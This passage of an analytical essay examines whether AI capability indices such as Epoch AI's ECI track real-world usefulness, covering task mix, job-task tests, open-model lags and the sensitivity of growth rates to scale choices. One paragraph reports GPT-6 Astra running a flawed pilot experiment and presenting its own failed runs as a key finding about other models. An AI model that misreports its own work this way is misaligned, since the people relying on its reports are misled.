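The Rails test also shows progress in cost that accuracy alone would miss:

| Model | Successful runs out of 63 | Cost of all runs | Cost per success |
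|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 | $146 | $2.56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 | $120 | $2.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58 | $75 | $1.29 |

Fable 5.1 succeeded in one more run out of 63 than Fable 5, at half the cost per success. Newer models can also take less time. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also scored higher, at 72.6% compared with 65.7%, but a user whose waiting time costs money might care more about saving about 35 minutes per task.

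Finally, a small gain can carry a model over a threshold that changes what people do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step, though Fable 5.1 was only two points above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index.

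### An organisation's own mix of tasks

The economist Joshua Gans has built a model of how benchmarks mislead buyers. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, starts from the fact that a benchmark scores a system on one mix of tasks, while each organisation has its own. Let pⱼ be the share of task type j in the benchmark, qⱼ its share in the organisation's work and Lⱼ the average loss from the system's errors on it. Then

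deployment loss − benchmark loss = Σ(qⱼ − pⱼ)Lⱼ

The difference is positive when the tasks that the system handles worst make up a larger share of the organisation's work than of the benchmark. Gans therefore treats the difference as a predictable effect of exposure rather than noise.

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of coding tasks and 35% of client letters. Its error rate is 11% on a benchmark that is 80% coding and 20% letters, but 26% at a firm whose work is 30% coding and 70% letters. A new version then cuts the coding error rate to 1% and makes as many errors on letters as before. The benchmark error rate falls by 29%, to 7.8%, while the firm's falls by only 5%, to 24.8%. The mix of tasks therefore affects the measured rate of improvement as well as the error rate itself.

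Gans advises providers to publish a separate result for each kind of task, which an organisation could then weight by its own mix of work. With the two error rates, the firm could have worked out its 26% before buying the system. The same information would help it decide when to introduce the system, which faults to fix and which outputs to check. Even then, the firm's error rates may differ from the published ones, because its letters may be harder than the benchmark's. Firms can also reduce their losses by giving the system only the work it does well.

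A tool that does well in testing can do much worse in use. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A different mix of patients could explain the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show the cause.

How much progress people notice also depends on what they use AI for. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who mainly wants help with emails could reasonably conclude that progress has stopped.

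Benchmarks that imitate paid work reduce the mismatch, but their makers still have to choose which work to include. APEX-Agents uses tasks written by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. Its makers revised the tasks, partly with language models, to make them harder, and Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says it is unclear how much this made them unrepresentative of actual work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking the best models, but it gives a poor estimate of what AI can do across the economy.

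### How well scores predict real work

One way to test the link is to give AI tasks that people regularly do at work and check at intervals how well it does them, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes. Anson Ho, lead author of the ECI's founding paper, tried AI on such tasks in February 2026, and it failed all of them.

By October, the two best models in the institute's larger test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements it would set for a human employee. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Hong and colleagues stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if a person had submitted it.

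GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that shows what its benchmark scores leave out. The model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems. But when asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

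The models in Hong's November test also fell short of the employee standard, even though Claude Fable 5.2 scores ten ECI points higher than Fable 5.1, a gain equal to more than eight months of growth at the recent rate. This is evidence against reading the ECI as a measure of readiness for a job. It doesn't rule out the weaker claim that higher scores go with better work, because a pass mark can't show how much the models improved below it. The October results support that claim, since the two models that did the best work also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI.

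Freelance projects give firmer evidence that outcomes have improved. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes real projects, from architecture to video animation, at a quality a paying client would accept. When the benchmark came out, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The best success rate has risen about sixfold, but the failure rate has fallen only from 97.5% to 84.2%. The newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, so improvements in the models may not account for the whole gain.

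Productivity is tied even less closely to benchmark scores, because it depends on how people work with a model. In a randomised trial METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. Data METR published in February 2026 suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the data unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, so the study probably missed some of those who gained most.

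*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. In their project CRUX, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This shows a gap at one date. They plan to repeat the measurements with newer models, which is necessary to find out whether the gap is growing. If it is, an index built mostly from automatically graded benchmarks will increasingly overstate progress on open-ended work.

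### The case for a summary number

A summary score can still be useful. A benchmark score reflects both general capability and factors specific to that test, and combining many benchmarks cancels much of the test-specific part. Suppose general capability explains 70% of the variance in each benchmark, and the rest is independent. One benchmark then has a correlation of √0.7, or 0.84, with general capability, while the average of ten has a correlation of √(0.7/0.73), or 0.98.

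A broad index is also harder to manipulate by choosing favourable results. With dozens of benchmarks, almost any developer can find one on which its new model leads. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good for the developer. A single score also suits broad questions, such as whether the best models are still improving quickly. A legislator asking that can't do much with 59 separate scores, and can look up the categories if a narrower question comes up.

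An index can answer such a question even if it is only loosely related to what people care about. Lewis distinguishes two links, one between a test score and the ability it measures, and one between that ability and what matters. A ranking is probably right as long as both links are positive. Suppose each is a correlation of 0.8 and the errors are independent, so the index correlates with the real outcome at 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that scores two standard deviations above another has an 88% chance of being better in practice. The size of its practical advantage is much less certain, and the index could measure it only if both links were almost exact.

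Combining more benchmarks can't remove errors they all share. If most of them use well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, adding more like them makes the index more precise but not a better guide to open-ended work.

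## Which growth comparisons a single scale can support

How much an index has to get right depends on the claim it is used to support. The ECI has to get far more right to show that progress has doubled in speed than to show that AI is still improving. The table ranks five common claims by how much they require of the index.

| Claim | What the scale must get right | Judged on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
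| The frontier rose | The order of the models | Holds |
| Model A trails the frontier by so many months | The order of the models, plus release dates | Holds, but the number of months depends on the battery |
| This year's gain exceeded last year's | Which of two gaps between models is larger | Depends on how the scale spaces the models |
| Progress was twice as fast | Equal units | Holds only if ECI points count as equal |
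| Capability grew by so many percent | Equal units and a true zero | Meaningless |

The first two claims stay the same under any order-preserving transformation of the scores, but the other three can change. For example, squaring every score or taking its logarithm keeps each record a record and doesn't change the date when the frontier first passed a given model.

Even the first claim requires a rise that is large relative to the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Claude Fable 5 set a record in June with 162.5 points, 0.8 more than GPT-5.5 Pro, but the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost completely. The rise over a year is clear, because the bottom of Claude Fable 5's interval is nine points above GPT-5, the best model of August 2025.

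### Lags in months

A model's lag is the time from when the frontier first reached its score to the model's release. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 16 June 2026 and scores 152.0. The frontier stood at 150.3 from 7 October 2025 and rose to 153.1 with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so GLM-5.2 lagged by just under seven months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April 2026, scores 149.2. GPT-5 passed that level on 7 August 2025, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro lagged by eight and a half months.

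These lags are uncertain because the scores are uncertain. GLM-5.2's 90% interval runs from 150.2 to 154.0, which would put it between 8.3 and 6.1 months behind if every other score were exact. Using Epoch AI's fitted trend line instead of actual release dates gives a lag of 8.6 months. This smooths out the jumps between releases, but unlike the lag based on releases, the result can change when the scores are transformed, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

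The choice of tests matters more. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares the model with earlier ones in mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, in short tasks and long simulated attacks on a company network. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates lags on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index.

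| Battery | Earlier model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| All four fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
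| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

CAISI and AISI looked for a model of similar strength, while the other two looked for the first model to reach the score. This small difference in definition can't account for a twofold range. Measuring a lag requires a scale that ranks models in the right order, though not one with equal units, and different test batteries rank the same models differently.

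*How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks without needing a composite index. For each benchmark, it sets a series of thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Open models are now 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. One reason for the difference may be that developers train for published tests.

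Part of that difference could come from how people run the tests. Evaluators often send private questions to open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse. The makers of some "private" benchmarks have also had to reveal questions to the developers of closed models. Both problems would exaggerate open models' lag on private tests. In addition, the first model to cross a threshold often does so with a little luck, which favours whichever group evaluators test more, usually the closed models.

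Sources disagree even on whether open models' lag is shrinking or growing. AISI found that their lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, on both public and private benchmarks.

A follower's lag in months can shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. If a developer always stays 7 ECI points behind the frontier, its lag is 14 months when the frontier gains 6 points a year and 6 months when the frontier gains 14. Lags also grow by a month every month until the follower's next release, so an average taken on release dates will be lower than an average over the whole year. This difference between averages may be why Epoch AI reports that open models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026 but by 8 points, which is nearly seven months of growth at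 the September rate.

### When one gain is certainly larger than another

Suppose one gain runs from 130 to 150 and another from 135 to 145. The first range contains the second, so the first gain is larger on any scale that preserves the order. If neither range contains the other, an order-preserving transformation can always reverse the comparison by stretching a part of the scale that only the smaller gain covers.

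Two successive years never meet this condition, because the second year's range starts where the first year's ends. The best ECI score rose from 136.6 in mid-September 2024 to 150.0 a year later and 162.5 on 1 September 2026. It gained 13.4 points in the first year and 12.5 in the second, so growth slowed slightly on this scale. On the exponential version of the founding paper's scale, which predicts the same benchmark scores, the second year's gain is 60% larger than the first.

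Comparisons between developers over the same period can meet the condition. Between late November 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic's best score rose from 150.0 to 162.5 and Google DeepMind's from 153.1 to 157.1. Anthropic started lower and finished higher, so if those estimates are right, its models gained more on this battery however the scale's points are spaced.

### Comparisons that hold under every reasonable choice

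Few interesting comparisons are certain in this strict sense, but many hold under every reasonable choice. Economists call this dominance.

If every benchmark in a set improves, any index that gives them all positive weights rises. Suppose two benchmarks, measured in equal units, gain 3 and 5 points in one year and 6 and 7 in the next. The second year was faster on both, so it is faster under any positive weights, but the weights determine whether it is closer to 1.4 or 2 times as fast.

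The same test works for the spacing of a scale. The best ECI score rose by 10.5 points in the 18 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1-mini (September 2024), and by 21.9 in the next 18 months. The two gains could still be equal in real capability if points higher up the scale represented less of it. If the capability per point fell at a constant rate, it would have to halve about every 14 or 15 points, so a point at the end of the three years would represent a fifth as much capability as one at the start.

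That is a severe bend, and the best-known alternative bends the other way, since each ECI point adds more minutes of time horizon than the last. The existence of a speed-up is therefore fairly robust to the choice of curve, but its size, "twice as fast", is not. The speed-up is more sensitive to GPT-4's score. If that score were at the bottom of its 90% interval, the first gain would be 15.9 points, and a curve on which a point's worth halves every 40 points would be enough to cancel the speed-up. Testing different curves also doesn't address the possibility that new benchmarks tilted the index towards reasoning.

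Dominance depends on which scales count as reasonable. Bond and Lang, for example, dismissed staircase-like scales for reading scores. Ruling out more scales makes more comparisons robust, so an analyst should state which ones they ruled out and why.

### What the founding paper's interval covers

Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 units a year. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 0.67 units, which is about 11 to 16 points a year on the published index. They also repeated the analysis in several ways.

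| Version | Units a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, data from 2023 on | 0.55 | 0.45–0.67 |
| 100 random selections of benchmarks | 0.54 (median) | 0.43–0.64 |
| Data from before 2023 added | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |
| Main data, before the bend in 2024 | 0.35 | Not given |
| Main data, after the bend | 0.69 | Not given |

The last three estimates all lie outside the main interval. The interval's width reflects how closely the record-setting models follow one straight line from 2023 on, but not the uncertainty about whether that period and a straight line are the right choices. The 0.55 figure averages a slower stretch and a faster one, so a forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue should not use that figure or its interval.

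Ho and colleagues have good reasons to distrust the data from before 2023, which add only about 100 scores from a handful of models. But their choice to leave these data out raises the estimated growth rate by about a third.

Using a different benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit barely changed the estimated capabilities, and requiring fewer benchmark results per model gave similar results with more outliers. For the straight-line alternative to the logistic curve, the paper reports the fit but not the implied growth rate.

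The interval also doesn't account for doubts about whether one dimension is enough to describe capability, whether old and new benchmarks measure the same ability, and whether the benchmarks represent anything beyond themselves. More data of the same kind would not resolve these doubts. The division into benchmarks is also partly arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any model's answers.

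Epoch AI's newer analysis goes further by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index, so its interval for the growth rate includes uncertainty in the models' scores. Every version still assumes a single capability and the same type of curve.

### How to test a published rate

A better check would vary the assumptions one at a time.

1. Refit the index on different batteries. Besides random selections, an analyst should try only the older benchmarks, only the newer ones, and a version that merges near-duplicates.
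2. Estimate the benchmarks' slopes from models released at about the same time, then use those slopes to measure growth between periods. If the rate depends heavily on which period supplied the slopes, the index has probably not kept measuring the same ability.
3. Try other link functions, including asymmetric ones, and report the growth rate under each as well as the fit.
4. Remove one domain at a time. If the rate drops sharply without mathematics or coding, it describes that field more than AI in general.
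5. Report the whole range, and say which comparisons held in every version.

Each refit produces its own scale, so units may differ between refits. Fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 every time would hide any difference between refits in the growth from one model to the other, as it does in Epoch AI's domain indices. Ratios, such as growth after September 2024 divided by growth before it, are safer to compare.

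Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration comes closest to this procedure. It compared several measures and curves, and it selected the models in four ways. One kept only record-setters, another kept all the main numbered releases from three leading companies, and a third filled in the days between records with a sloping line so that a burst of small releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch AI also dropped observations one at a time, or in short blocks, to see whether a different curve would then predict best.

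The main conclusion, an acceleration on three of the four measures, held for all four ways of selecting models. But several curves predicted about equally well, and Epoch AI wrote that it "cannot pin down a precise growth rate". The study did not remove domains from the ECI or change its link function, so the true range is probably wider than it found.

### What the alternatives give up

Analysts who distrust a single rate have several other ways to describe progress.

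| Alternative | Main advantage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A rate for each domain | Shows where progress is fast or slow | A single answer, and it still needs equal units |
| Dates when AI first did named tasks | Needs no scale at all | Any measure of progress between or beyond the tasks |
| Lags | Need only order and dates | The growth of the frontier itself |
| Economic measures | Bear directly on what people care about | Early warning, and a clean separation of capability from price and adoption |

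Separate growth rates for each domain are useful to someone with a specific concern, such as cyber defence. But they have the same problem as a single overall rate, because "mathematics" and "software" are also mixtures of skills. Separate axes of ability and ADeLe's 18 scales share this problem, and they give the reader more numbers to interpret.

The most concrete option is to give dates for AI's progress on particular tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that AI scores on a test about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Anyone can understand that without knowing what a point on a capability scale means. But someone has to choose the tasks, and people tend to remember the ones that AI has just mastered. A list of dates also can't show whether AI is close to mastering the next task.

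The lag between closed and open models helps estimate how long defenders have before an ability of today's best closed models becomes available to everyone. But a lag measured today is the time since closed models first reached the level that open models have only just reached. Open models may take more or less time to reach the current frontier.

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary because people know that a doubling of unemployment should worry them, but not whether an ECI of 300 should. Economic measures can also pick up changes that capability scores miss. Lewis notes that AI agents transformed the way many programmers work, while the time horizon stayed on its trend.

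Trends measured in money aren't necessarily safe to extrapolate, even though money has a true zero and equal units. A reader replying to Lewis observed that if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

### How far the two sides disagree

Epoch AI's case for a single number is modest. Ho and colleagues wanted to see whether the simplest possible method was informative before anyone built a more complicated one, and they invite others to add dimensions. The results justify the attempt. Their capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-dimensional equation predicts a model's results with an average R² of 0.81.

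Lewis recommends asking narrower questions and answering each with evidence specific to it. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at incidents, insurance premiums, newly discovered software flaws, tests of hacking ability and the testimony of people in the field. Each is imperfect, but most are concrete enough to support testable predictions. This is good advice for narrow questions, but it helps less with broad ones, and Lewis accepts that the answers to those will remain inconclusive.

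Another reader replied that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" already agrees with Lewis. This is mostly right. METR has repeatedly warned against reading its time horizons as a measure of all work, and Epoch AI calls the absolute slope of the ECI meaningless.

Epoch AI and Lewis still disagree about changes in the slope. Epoch AI treats a steeper line as a sign of faster progress, and Lewis objects that this assumes equal units, which nobody has established. A rise or a lag is meaningful whichever view is right, but every claim that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on whether the units are equal, unless the change is large enough to show up on every reasonable scale.
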